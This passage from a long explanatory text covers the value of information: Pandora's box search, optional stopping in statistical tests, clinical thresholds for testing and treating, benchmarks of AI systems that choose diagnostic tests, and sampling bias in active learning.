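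Starting with omega is worth 78, and starting with alpha is worth 75. Even if alpha saves 100, omega is still worth trying, so a firm that starts with alpha will develop both whatever it finds. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for this kind of reversal. A firm that starts with omega can skip alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, which accounts for the difference of 3. A box's bad outcomes don't affect its place in the order. For example, alpha's reservation price would still be 70 if its 55 became 0.

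Small changes to the problem can make the rule fail, as Weitzman stressed. If the firm can afford to develop only one process, it should choose alpha, even though the rule puts omega first. If the contents of one box are a clue to the contents of another, opening the first has an extra value that the reservation price leaves out. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies searchers who may take a box unopened, as people do when they buy a house without a survey. Suppose the 15 spent on alpha only revealed how much it would save, and the firm could adopt alpha without spending it. After a failure with omega, the firm should then do so, since either possible saving is better than none, and the expected total rises from 78 to 90.

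### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

Scientists rarely write down how bad a mistake would be. They usually compute a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect, and announce a finding when the p-value is below 5%. If they analyze the data once, at a time fixed in advance, they will announce an effect in at most 5% of the cases where there is none.

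Many don't analyze the data only once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyzed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. Each extra look gives chance another opportunity to produce a p-value below 5%, and Pocock calculated how fast the false alarms mount up for equally spaced looks:

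| Looks at the data | False alarms if each look uses 5% | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the false-positive rate is 53%, and a researcher who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to find a "significant" difference between two identical treatments. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, but the practice remained common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

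The last column of Pocock's table shows the simplest repair, a *group-sequential design*, in which researchers fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the last look, tumors had shrunk in 53% of patients on one drug combination and 34% on the other, a difference with a p-value of about 4%. That would have been significant in a single test, but the five-look design required a p-value below 1.58%, so Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

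Other designs save most of the allowance for the end. The O'Brien–Fleming design makes it very hard to stop at an early look but leaves a threshold of about 4% for the last of five looks (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*). The lymphoma result would have been borderline under that design, which is one reason researchers have to choose the design before they see the data. *Alpha-spending* methods, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, let the timing of the looks vary by allocating the 5% according to how much data has arrived. American and European regulators endorsed such designs in guidance first published in 1998, according to Gluud and Thorlund's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (James Lind Library, 2025).

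### Tests that allow any number of looks

*Anytime-valid* tests go further and let the researcher look after every observation and stop for any reason. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as bets. Suppose a skeptic suspects that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The skeptic starts with $1 and, before each toss, bets 60% of the money on heads and 40% on tails at fair odds. Heads then multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, these average to 1, so the skeptic can't expect to gain. If the money grows to $20, that is evidence against fairness.

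With a fair coin, the probability that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, and Wald's counting argument is enough to show it. Every sequence that takes the money to $20 is at least 20 times as probable with a 60% coin as with a fair one. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 with the 60% coin, so it is at most 1/20 with the fair coin. The bound covers the whole infinite run, so it holds no matter when or how often anyone looks.

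The boundary of 20 is Wald's (1 − β)/α with β set to zero, so the skeptic keeps Wald's upper boundary and drops the lower one. The skeptic will eventually detect a 60% coin, after about 150 tosses on average. A single ordinary test planned for 150 tosses would detect it a little under 80% of the time. However, the skeptic's rule has no point at which to stop and accept that the coin is fair. With a fair coin, at least 95% of runs would go on forever unless the skeptic gave up.

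A valid bet can also be useless. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, a skeptic who bets as if it were 60% will lose almost everything in the long run. The same is true for any coin whose chance of heads is above 50% but below about 55%. The usual remedy is to split the initial dollar among bets on many possible biases, so that the money on a nearly correct bias grows and eventually makes up most of the total. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a formally valid test of this kind can have no power if the researcher chooses its boundary badly.

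### Does the stopping rule matter to the evidence?

Many Bayesians think the problem of repeated looks is a defect of p-values. Suppose two researchers each toss a coin, and both get nine heads and then three tails. The first had planned to stop after 12 tosses, and the second at the third tail. If they test for a bias toward heads, the first researcher's p-value is 7.3% and the second's is 3.3%, so only the second has a significant result. These Bayesians find it absurd that the same tosses should count differently because of what the researcher had planned.

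A likelihood ratio avoids this. The sequence is 1.2⁹ × 0.8³ = 2.64 times as probable with a 60% coin as with a fair one, whatever either researcher had planned. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that a stopping rule can make some data especially likely, but it does so equally under both hypotheses, so its effect cancels out of the ratio. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace the general principle to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s.

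The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder checked this by simulation in 2014, and *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes the result. He generated 20,000 experiments in which an effect was absent and 20,000 in which its size came from a bell curve. He sampled in each until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or he had 25 observations. The odds were still accurate, in that among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for an effect, about ten times as many had an effect as didn't.

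That guarantee depends on where the effects came from. Rouder drew them from the same bell curve that the analysis used as its *prior*, the starting belief about the size of the effect. De Heide and Grünwald point out that most researchers who use Bayesian tests take a default prior for convenience and wouldn't bet on it. When they set the quantities that such priors describe to particular values, instead of drawing them from the prior, the reported odds generally stopped matching the true frequencies once the researcher could choose when to stop. Some default priors also depend on the sample size or the design of the experiment. The stopping rule then affects the prior, so even by Bayesian reasoning it is not irrelevant.

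It also fails when the decision to stop carries information of its own. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule *informative* if it depends on the unknown quantity other than through the data. For example, if a colleague who already knows the coin's bias decides when to stop, the moment they choose is evidence about the bias, and a Bayesian has to include it.

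Where neither problem arises, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The Bayesian wants to know how strongly the data favor one hypothesis, which doesn't depend on the stopping plan, while the critic wants to know how often a procedure would mislead people if there were nothing to find, which does. For two exact hypotheses, such as a fair coin and a 60% coin, one number serves both purposes, because the Bayesian's likelihood ratio equals the skeptic's money. A Bayesian who waits for a ratio of 20 will therefore be fooled by a fair coin at most 5% of the time, however long they keep tossing. Ramdas and colleagues note that this doesn't hold in general when the hypothesis under test is vague, for example that the coin lands heads *at most* half the time. The Bayesian then averages over the possible biases, so false alarms can be rare on average but common at some biases. Someone who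 is deciding for themselves, with a prior they really believe, can accept that, but a regulator reading a drug company's trial has no reason to share the company's prior and has good reason to ask for the error rate.

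## When should a doctor test, treat or do neither?

Unlike the coin-tosser, doctors can seldom repeat an observation dozens of times. More often they have one patient, one treatment and one imperfect test, and must decide whether to treat now, test first or do neither. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for this choice in two papers, in 1975 and 1980. The rule applies the value of information to a single patient and needs only a few numbers.

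### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it is worth

pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero when p = H/(B + H), the *treatment threshold* of the 1975 paper. If B = 9 and H = 1, the doctor should treat only when p is above 10%.

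The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how doctors weigh the benefit of treatment against its harm from the probability at which they would treat. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, describes patients who may have a clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many doctors say they would start blood thinners in such a patient if the probability of a clot were 5 to 10%. They are acting as if the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is 9 to 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't.

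### Where testing pays

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test. A fraction Se of sick patients test positive, and a fraction Sp of healthy ones test negative. The test also does some harm c to everyone who takes it, through pain, risk, delay or expense. If the doctor tests and then treats only after a positive result, the expected gain over doing nothing is

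p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) × H − c

Two thresholds follow:

1. Testing and doing nothing are equally good when this expression is zero. That gives the *testing threshold*, p = [(1 − Sp)H + c] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B].
2. Testing and treating at once are equally good when it equals pB − (1 − p)H. That gives the *test-treatment threshold*, p = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas and adds that, when several tests are available, the best single test is the one with the largest value after subtracting its cost and harm.

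Suppose again that B = 9 and H = 1, and that the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients and causes 0.05 of harm. Treating is worth 10p − 1, and testing is worth 8.2p − 0.15. Testing is better than doing nothing when p is above about 1.8%, and better than treating immediately when p is below about 47%.

| Probability of disease | Treat now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
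| 1% | −0.90 | −0.07 | Neither |
| 5% | −0.50 | 0.26 | Test |
| 10% | 0 | 0.67 | Test |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.31 | Test |
| 60% | 5.00 | 4.77 | Treat |

At a 50% probability of disease, the doctor shouldn't test, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 10%, where treating is still at least as good as not treating. The primer recommends testing at intermediate probabilities and also near the treatment threshold. With these numbers, the recommendations conflict because 50% is intermediate but well above the threshold, and the doctor should go by the threshold.

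A test that could change the decision can still do more harm than good. If the probability of disease is 1.5%, a positive result would raise it to 12% and the doctor would treat, but so few patients would benefit that testing leads to an average net loss of about 0.03.

Before subtracting its harm, the test is worth the most at the treatment threshold, where its value is 0.72. The more harmful the test, the narrower the testing zone. With a harm of 0.5, the zone runs only from 7.3% to 22%. With a harm of 0.72, the two thresholds meet at 10% and the zone disappears, so no patient should have the test, however unsure the doctor is.

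### Whose benefit, and whose harm?

In this example, a patient with a 5% chance of disease falls inside the testing zone. But if she dreads the treatment's side effects as much as she values being cured, her H is 9 and her treatment threshold is 50%. A positive result would raise the probability of disease only to 32%, so she would decline treatment anyway and the test would be pointless. If another patient hardly minds the treatment and his H is 0.2, his test-treatment threshold falls to 12%. At a 20% chance of disease, he should skip the test and take the drug.

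Doctors have no standard values for these weights. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that clinicians and patients weigh the risks differently and that, despite several attempts, there is no agreed method for setting the treatment threshold.

There is also a trap in the definition of disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, object that the model counts the same risk twice when a disease is defined by the very outcome that treatment prevents. They use a trial in patients who had finished 6 to 12 months of treatment for a blood clot and then took either a blood thinner or a placebo. New clots appeared in 7.1% of the placebo group and 1.3% of the treated group, a reduction of 81%. The researchers put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the usual calculation is to treat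 when

P × 7.1% × 81.2% is greater than 4.8%

where P is the probability of disease. That requires P to be above 83%, and no doctor waits for anything like that. The mistake is that if "disease" means a new clot, 7.1% already is its probability, and multiplying by P brings it in again.

They fix this by setting P to 1, since every patient in the trial certainly has a tendency to form clots. The threshold should instead be the probability of a new clot above which treatment is worthwhile, which is 4.8/81.2, or 5.9%. On average, patients think a bleed is about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For the patients who would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, it is 0.3%.

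Djulbegovic and colleagues add that in such cases a test's sensitivity and specificity should play no part. This is right for a test for a condition the patient is already known to have. But a test that predicted *recurrence* could still be worth doing, because it might move a patient's risk across the 5.9% threshold.

### What doctors actually do

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, measured doctors' thresholds directly. They showed 200 clinicians in the United States and Switzerland descriptions of patients, randomly varied the stated probability of disease, and asked whether the clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in.

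For influenza, US doctors began testing when the chance of disease reached 4.5% and Swiss doctors when it reached 32%, so a patient with a 20% chance of flu would typically be tested in the US but not in Switzerland. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, US doctors were ready to treat without further tests at 76% and Swiss doctors at 58%. Other differences could have been due to chance, including the difference in when doctors began testing for acute coronary syndrome (3.8% in the US and 0.7% in Switzerland). Both groups tested over a wider range of probabilities for acute coronary syndrome than for flu, which is sensible because a mistake can do more harm. Two of the five scenarios, on leg clots and urinary infections, gave no clear results, perhaps because they were poorly worded.

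The survey can't show which country's doctors are right, since costs and health systems differ. It also gave the doctors the probability, which in practice they have to estimate, and they do this badly. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 US primary-care practitioners, just over half of them still in residency training. Each estimated the probability of disease in several short cases, before a test and after each possible result. The table compares their median answers with the range that an expert panel drew from published research.

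| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (evidence: 25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

The errors have different causes. For pneumonia, practitioners gave a negative X-ray about the right weight, but their estimates before the test were far too high. For heart disease, they also overreacted to the test. A positive stress test should multiply the odds of disease by 2 to 2.7, but the median practitioner multiplied them by 21. Another question gave all the numbers needed to work out the answer. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among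 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one sick person test positive, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the US practitioners would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia. This may be reasonable. The primer suggests that the treatment threshold for pneumonia can be below 10%, and the true probability after a negative X-ray is still 10 to 19%. Using the X-ray to decide about antibiotics is harder to defend. Almost all of the practitioners would prescribe them after a positive result, so for most of them the result would not change the decision.

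### How AI systems choose tests

Many patients could have any of a dozen diseases, so the doctor must also choose the order of tests. The simplest case is a patient who has exactly one of the diseases, each of which has its own perfect test. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) shows that the doctor then spends the least on average by testing in descending order of the disease's probability divided by the test's cost. Suppose disease X has a probability of 50% and its test costs $1,000, while disease Y has a probability of 10% and its test costs $50. Testing for X first, and then for Y if necessary, costs $1,025 on average. Testing for Y first costs $950 on average, although Y is much less likely.

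Real tests are imperfect and give evidence about several diseases at once, so no such simple rule covers them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a benchmark to measure how well language models choose tests and reach a diagnosis. It uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The model being evaluated sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals only what the first one asks for, inventing a plausible result if the original doctors never ran the test. A third model grades the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and tests cost what a large US health system charges.

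The team also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests that distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the work.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 US and UK physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
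| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues write that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, but didn't compare how much information each would provide per dollar. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel began by asking the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

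Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced diagnostic accuracy more than four times that of experienced physicians. Critics found the comparison unfair. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians were all generalists working without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. Fortune (2025) added that the cases were all complex. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues more broadly that text-only contests put doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally have the patient in front of them. The Microsoft team concedes much of this. The objections weaken the claim about doctors but not the comparison between o3 and the panel, which both worked on the same cases under the same rules.

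The choice of cases is a bigger problem for the question of when to test. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark never rewards choosing neither to test nor to treat. It also doesn't set a value on a correct diagnosis. Going from the budgeted panel to the combined panels costs about $4,800 more per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or roughly $85,000 per extra correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on B, which varies by disease.

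In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) later tested an agent called MIRA on more ordinary patients, using emergency cases from real hospital records that covered eight conditions such as appendicitis and pneumonia. MIRA questioned a simulated patient and ordered tests. On 311 cases it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who used the same system. The study addresses the complaint about rare diseases but not the one about text, and here too every patient had one of the target diseases.

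In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain into a task with priced tests. They included only patients who were then admitted to the hospital, but didn't filter by diagnosis. They ran ten openly available models, which were not the strongest of the time, on 400 of the visits. The best was right about half the time, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of heart attacks, lung clots and other emergencies.

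The researchers also measured separately how well models chose tests and how well they interpreted them. They scored each model with only the opening description, with the whole record, and when it had to order its own tests. When ordering their own tests, most models achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of the improvement in score that the full record could have given them. In a typical failure, a model took one normal blood test as ruling out a heart attack and never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot in the lung or a torn aorta.

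The most accurate model was also the cheapest, with a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 30% of the emergencies. A slightly less accurate model that spent $374 missed 24.5%. The gap is only eight patients and may be due to chance. Still, a missed heart attack matters far more than a misnamed muscle strain, so a score that counts them equally can favor the wrong model. Four Chinese emergency physicians did worse than the most accurate model and spent $613, but they worked from machine-translated records in an unfamiliar system.

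A panel of simulated doctors may not be the best way to choose tests. *CDPR* (2026) reports that a small model trained to order tests did better than several models deliberating together, which tended to ask for extra confirmatory tests. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, accuracy was 87.1% with a critic and 88.4% without one. MAI-DxO's savings may come more from the simulated doctor assigned to object to expensive tests than from the debate.

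Newer models still struggle when they are scored on the whole workup. *KlinikeBench* (2026) also checks whether the model ran the required tests and asked the essential questions. The highest strict success rate it reports is 29.4%, for Claude Opus 5.

Like Neth's Ann, a model that diagnoses patients can do worse after gathering more information. Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, trained a small language model on emergency visits for abdominal pain. It was wrong in 28.3% of cases when it diagnosed from the patient's history alone, and in 34.3% after a full set of tests. When the model chose when to stop testing, it ordered 1.53 tests per patient on average and was wrong in 30.8% of cases.

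Wu and Rus added a separate program that estimates how likely the current diagnosis is to be wrong. The program then accepts the diagnosis, lets the model continue or hands the case over for review. The average fell to 0.68 tests, and the error rate fell to 16.9% among the 79% of patients whom the system diagnosed itself. Some of that improvement comes from handing over the hard cases. The researchers call the result exploratory because they had already seen the evaluation answers during earlier development.

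## Which examples should a learner ask about, and how does choosing them distort the data?

A doctor orders a test to help one patient. An answer can also be useful because it improves predictions about thousands of other cases. Suppose the cloud account holds 1,000 unclaimed storage volumes instead of one. A program could learn to predict which are live from examples with the right answers attached. These answers are called *labels*, and an engineer has to spend an hour tracing a volume to supply one. In *active learning*, the program chooses which examples the engineer labels. Other kinds of labeling can take much longer. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking every speech sound in one minute of audio can take a trained linguist nearly seven hours.

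### Ten labels instead of hundreds

If the 1,000 volumes are sorted by how recently anyone used them, and every volume on the recent side of a hidden cut-off is live while the rest are test copies, the learner can always find the cut-off exactly with ten labels. It first asks about the middle volume. If that volume is live, the cut-off lies on the older side, and otherwise it lies on the newer side. Each further question halves the remaining positions. Ten labels are enough because the cut-off has 1,001 possible positions and ten halvings can distinguish 1,024.

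A learner that labels volumes at random can only place the cut-off in the middle of the remaining gap. On average, it misclassifies about 40 volumes after 10 labels, about 5 after 100, and about 1 after 380. The advantage of choosing which examples to label grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that halving needs about 20 labels where random labeling needs a million.

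The gains are smaller for most data, because a single cut-off doesn't separate them cleanly. In Settles's example, a program learns to tell online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it is right 81% of the time if it chose which posts to have labeled, and 73% if they were picked at random.

The gain can disappear when most answers rule out very little. Suppose instead that only ten volumes are live and they sit next to each other somewhere in the order. The learner can ask about every tenth volume, since any run of ten includes exactly one of those. But each "test copy" answer rules out only about 1% of the possible positions, so the search takes about 50 labels on average and sometimes 99, while random labeling takes about 91 to find a live volume. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* proves more generally that if the positive examples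 are a fraction ε of the data and could be anywhere, every method needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. If half the volumes were live, a few random labels would find one, and halving would then find both ends of the run.

Noise also limits how much a learner gains by choosing its examples. Suppose the best rule available to the learner still has an error rate of ν, and the learner must come within ε of that rate. Random labeling needs about ν/ε² labels, and for some data every active learner needs at least about ν²/ε², with the same constants left out of both figures. If ν is 10% and ε is 1%, these are 1,000 and 100, so on such data choosing examples reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of ten.

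### Four rules for choosing

When the examples don't lie on a line, a learner usually gives each unlabeled example a score and asks about the one with the highest. Let x be an example, y its unknown label, θ the *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that determine the model's predictions), and H the entropy. Four common scores are:

- **Uncertainty sampling:** H[y | x]. For a yes-or-no label, this picks the example whose predicted probability is nearest 50%.
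- **Query by committee:** −Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C), where C models, all trained on the labels so far, each vote on the answer, and V(y) is the number that vote for y. This picks the example that splits the vote most evenly.
- **Information about the parameters:** H[θ] minus the average of H[θ | x, y] over the labels that x might have.
- **Information about predictions:** H[y\* | x\*] minus the average of H[y\* | x\*, x, y], where x\* is an example that the model will have to predict later and y\* is its label. The score averages this over the possible x\* as well.

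The score for parameters is Lindley's measure applied to a learning program. David MacKay proposed it in 1992, in work that includes *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. It is hard to compute directly, because the learner would have to work out a new belief about all its parameters for every possible label of every candidate. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by rewriting the same quantity as

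H[y | x] − the average of H[y | x, θ] over the current belief about θ

Both entropies now concern a single label. The first is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the part that would remain if the parameters were known. Their difference, the reducible part, is large when plausible parameter settings each make confident predictions that conflict with one another, so Houlsby and colleagues call the rule *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD.

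*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) argues for the score based on predictions, which it calls *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG). *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces this idea to MacKay too.

Three volumes show how the rules differ. Suppose the learner is unsure about two separate things, each at even odds. The first is whether the tag "tmp" means "temporary" or was used by a team for its main service. The second is whether a code from a now-closed subsidiary means "live" or "test copy". The finished program will sort new volumes with the "tmp" tag but will never encounter the subsidiary's code again. All scores are in bits.

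| Volume | Chance that it is live, under the two readings | Uncertainty | Vote entropy | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tmp" tag, but other signs make it a toss-up | 49% or 51% | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| "tmp" tag, otherwise ordinary | 5% or 95% | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| The subsidiary's code | 0% or 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling and vote entropy can't distinguish between the three volumes, although the first one's label is nearly pure noise. A committee can avoid this by comparing its members' probabilities instead of their votes. If the committee reflects the learner's belief, the usual way of comparing them gives the same scores as BALD. BALD correctly passes over the first volume but picks the subsidiary's, so an engineer has to decipher a code that the program will never need. EPIG picks the ordinary "tmp" volume.

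BALD can lead a learner to gather an unlimited amount of irrelevant information. In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, a learner measures the height of an unknown curve at points it chooses, but only the stretch between 0 and 1 matters. The curve's heights at distant points are unrelated, so ten noisy measurements at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 provide five bits of information about the curve but practically none about that stretch. With more measurements, spaced farther apart, the information about the curve grows without limit while the information about the stretch goes to zero.

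The same thing happened in their experiments. In a simulated task with two kinds of points, BALD became less accurate as the pool of unlabeled examples grew, because a larger pool contains more oddities. With a pool of 100,000 examples, it did much worse than choosing examples at random. Another task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD by more there than on pools with fewer irrelevant images. EPIG did well even when the researchers didn't specify which examples mattered and let it treat the whole pool as typical.

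*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG ignores how a label would help the learner set its *hyperparameters*, such as how quickly a curve tends to vary. This matters early on, because a learner that misjudges how quickly a curve varies will also misjudge which measurements would be informative. A learner may also need to predict something other than a label. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts the approach to estimating how much a treatment would change the outcome for different kinds of people, which nobody can observe directly because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't.

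EPIG still measures information in bits. It treats every later prediction as equally important, whereas the person with the storage volumes loses 100 by deleting a live one and only 1 by keeping a test copy. Some learners do estimate how much each label would reduce their future losses, which is essentially the value of information. Settles says this may require more computation than any other approach, since the learner may have to retrain its model for every possible answer to every possible question.

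### Choosing comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and says which is better. The same scores apply to these comparisons. Houlsby and colleagues treat each pair as one example and assume that a person prefers answer u to answer v with probability Φ(f(u) − f(v)). Here f is the unknown quality of an answer, scaled to account for the noise in people's choices, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x.

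Suppose the learner is certain that two answers, u and v, are equally good. The person is equally likely to choose either, so the choice has an entropy of one bit, but it reveals nothing about f. Now suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that u is better by 2 and that v is better by 2. The learner still gives each choice even odds, but the person will choose the better answer with 98% probability, so the comparison provides about 0.84 bits of information about f. A developer who pays for the comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes would value the two pairs equally and could spend much of the budget on ties.

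### The group that the learner never asks about

Once a learner chooses its own examples, its labels no longer represent the population. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how much harm this can do with four groups of points on a line. In terms of storage volumes, ordered from the longest idle to the most recently used, their example looks like this:

| Group | Share of all volumes | Truth |
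|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 45% | Test copies |
| Second | 5% | Live (perhaps a yearly accounting job uses them) |
| Third | 5% | Older half test copies, newer half live |
| Newest | 45% | Live |

The learner must use a single cut-off. The best one is just before the second group and misclassifies only the older half of the third group, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels. If there are ten, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, the learner puts its first cut-off between those groups, which in this example falls inside the third group. It then repeatedly asks about the volume nearest the cut-off. Each answer moves the cut-off a little, but never out of the third group. The cut-off ends up in the middle of that group, and the learner has an error of 5% because it mislabels the whole second group.

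Even infinitely many more labels wouldn't help, because the learner is confident that the volumes in the second group are test copies and never asks about them. Its cut-off agrees with every label it has collected, so its measured error rate is zero. Its extra errors are also the more harmful kind. Out of 1,000 volumes, the learner's cut-off deletes 50 live ones and loses 5,000, while the best cut-off keeps 25 test copies and misses a gain of 25.

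According to Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth's *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), MacKay noticed this kind of bias in 1992 but dismissed it. He argued that the learner chooses each example using only what it has already seen, so the choice cancels out when it compares hypotheses. Many Bayesians consider stopping rules irrelevant for the same reason. The argument is right if one of the hypotheses is true, but here no single cut-off is right about all four groups. A learner that also considered rules with several cut-offs would still be unsure about the second group, and would have a reason to ask about it. MacKay warned that his criteria assume a correct set of hypotheses and that this might be their main weakness. Good's theorem needs a similar assumption, because it averages over results using the agent's own probabilities.

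Even a learner limited to one cut-off can avoid the trap by keeping track of every cut-off that is still possible, instead of only the best one so far. After ten labels from the two large groups, the cut-off could be anywhere between them. The cut-offs in that range give the second group different labels, so the learner asks about it. Dasgupta's survey describes how to extend this method to noisy data, where every cut-off makes some mistakes. The learner discards a cut-off only when it has made more mistakes than the best one by a margin too large for chance to explain.

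Dasgupta and Hsu's learner instead divides the data into clusters before it sees any labels, then asks about random members of each cluster. It moves on from clusters whose labels nearly all agree and splits up the mixed ones. Because its picks within a cluster are random, they fairly represent that cluster.

### Making each label count for the ones not collected

A more general fix is to change how much each label counts. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner sees examples one at a time. For each, it chooses a probability p of asking for the label, and if it asks, it counts that label 1/p times. An example with p = 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of counting ten times and otherwise doesn't count, so on average it counts once, as it would if the learner had asked for every label.

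Suppose the learner asks about every volume in the third group and one in ten of the others. With 1,000 volumes, it collects about 145 labels, of which about five come from the second group. If all labels count equally, the cut-off inside the third group has 5 errors and the better cut-off has 25, so the learner still picks the worse one, even though it now has the evidence against it. With the weights, the error totals become 50 and 25, and it picks the better one.

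The weights are right only on average. About 11% of the time, two or fewer labels come from the second group, and then the learner still picks the wrong cut-off. Smaller probabilities make this worse, because a few labels then carry very large weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the learner approaches the best available rule as long as p never falls below some fixed minimum.

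They also suggest how to set p. The learner keeps all the rules that could still be the best, and the more their losses on the new example could differ, the larger p is. If all the remaining rules make the same prediction, p can safely be zero, because the label would count for or against all of them equally. With this choice of p, the learner never needs many more labels than it would with ordinary random labeling. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses these weights to bound how far a model's performance on data it chose can differ from its performance on new data.

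Most practical systems choose from a fixed pool and never pick the same example twice, so the chance of picking each remaining example changes at every step. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights for this case. If the pool has N examples, the learner will label M of them, and it picked its m-th example with probability q, the loss on that example gets the weight

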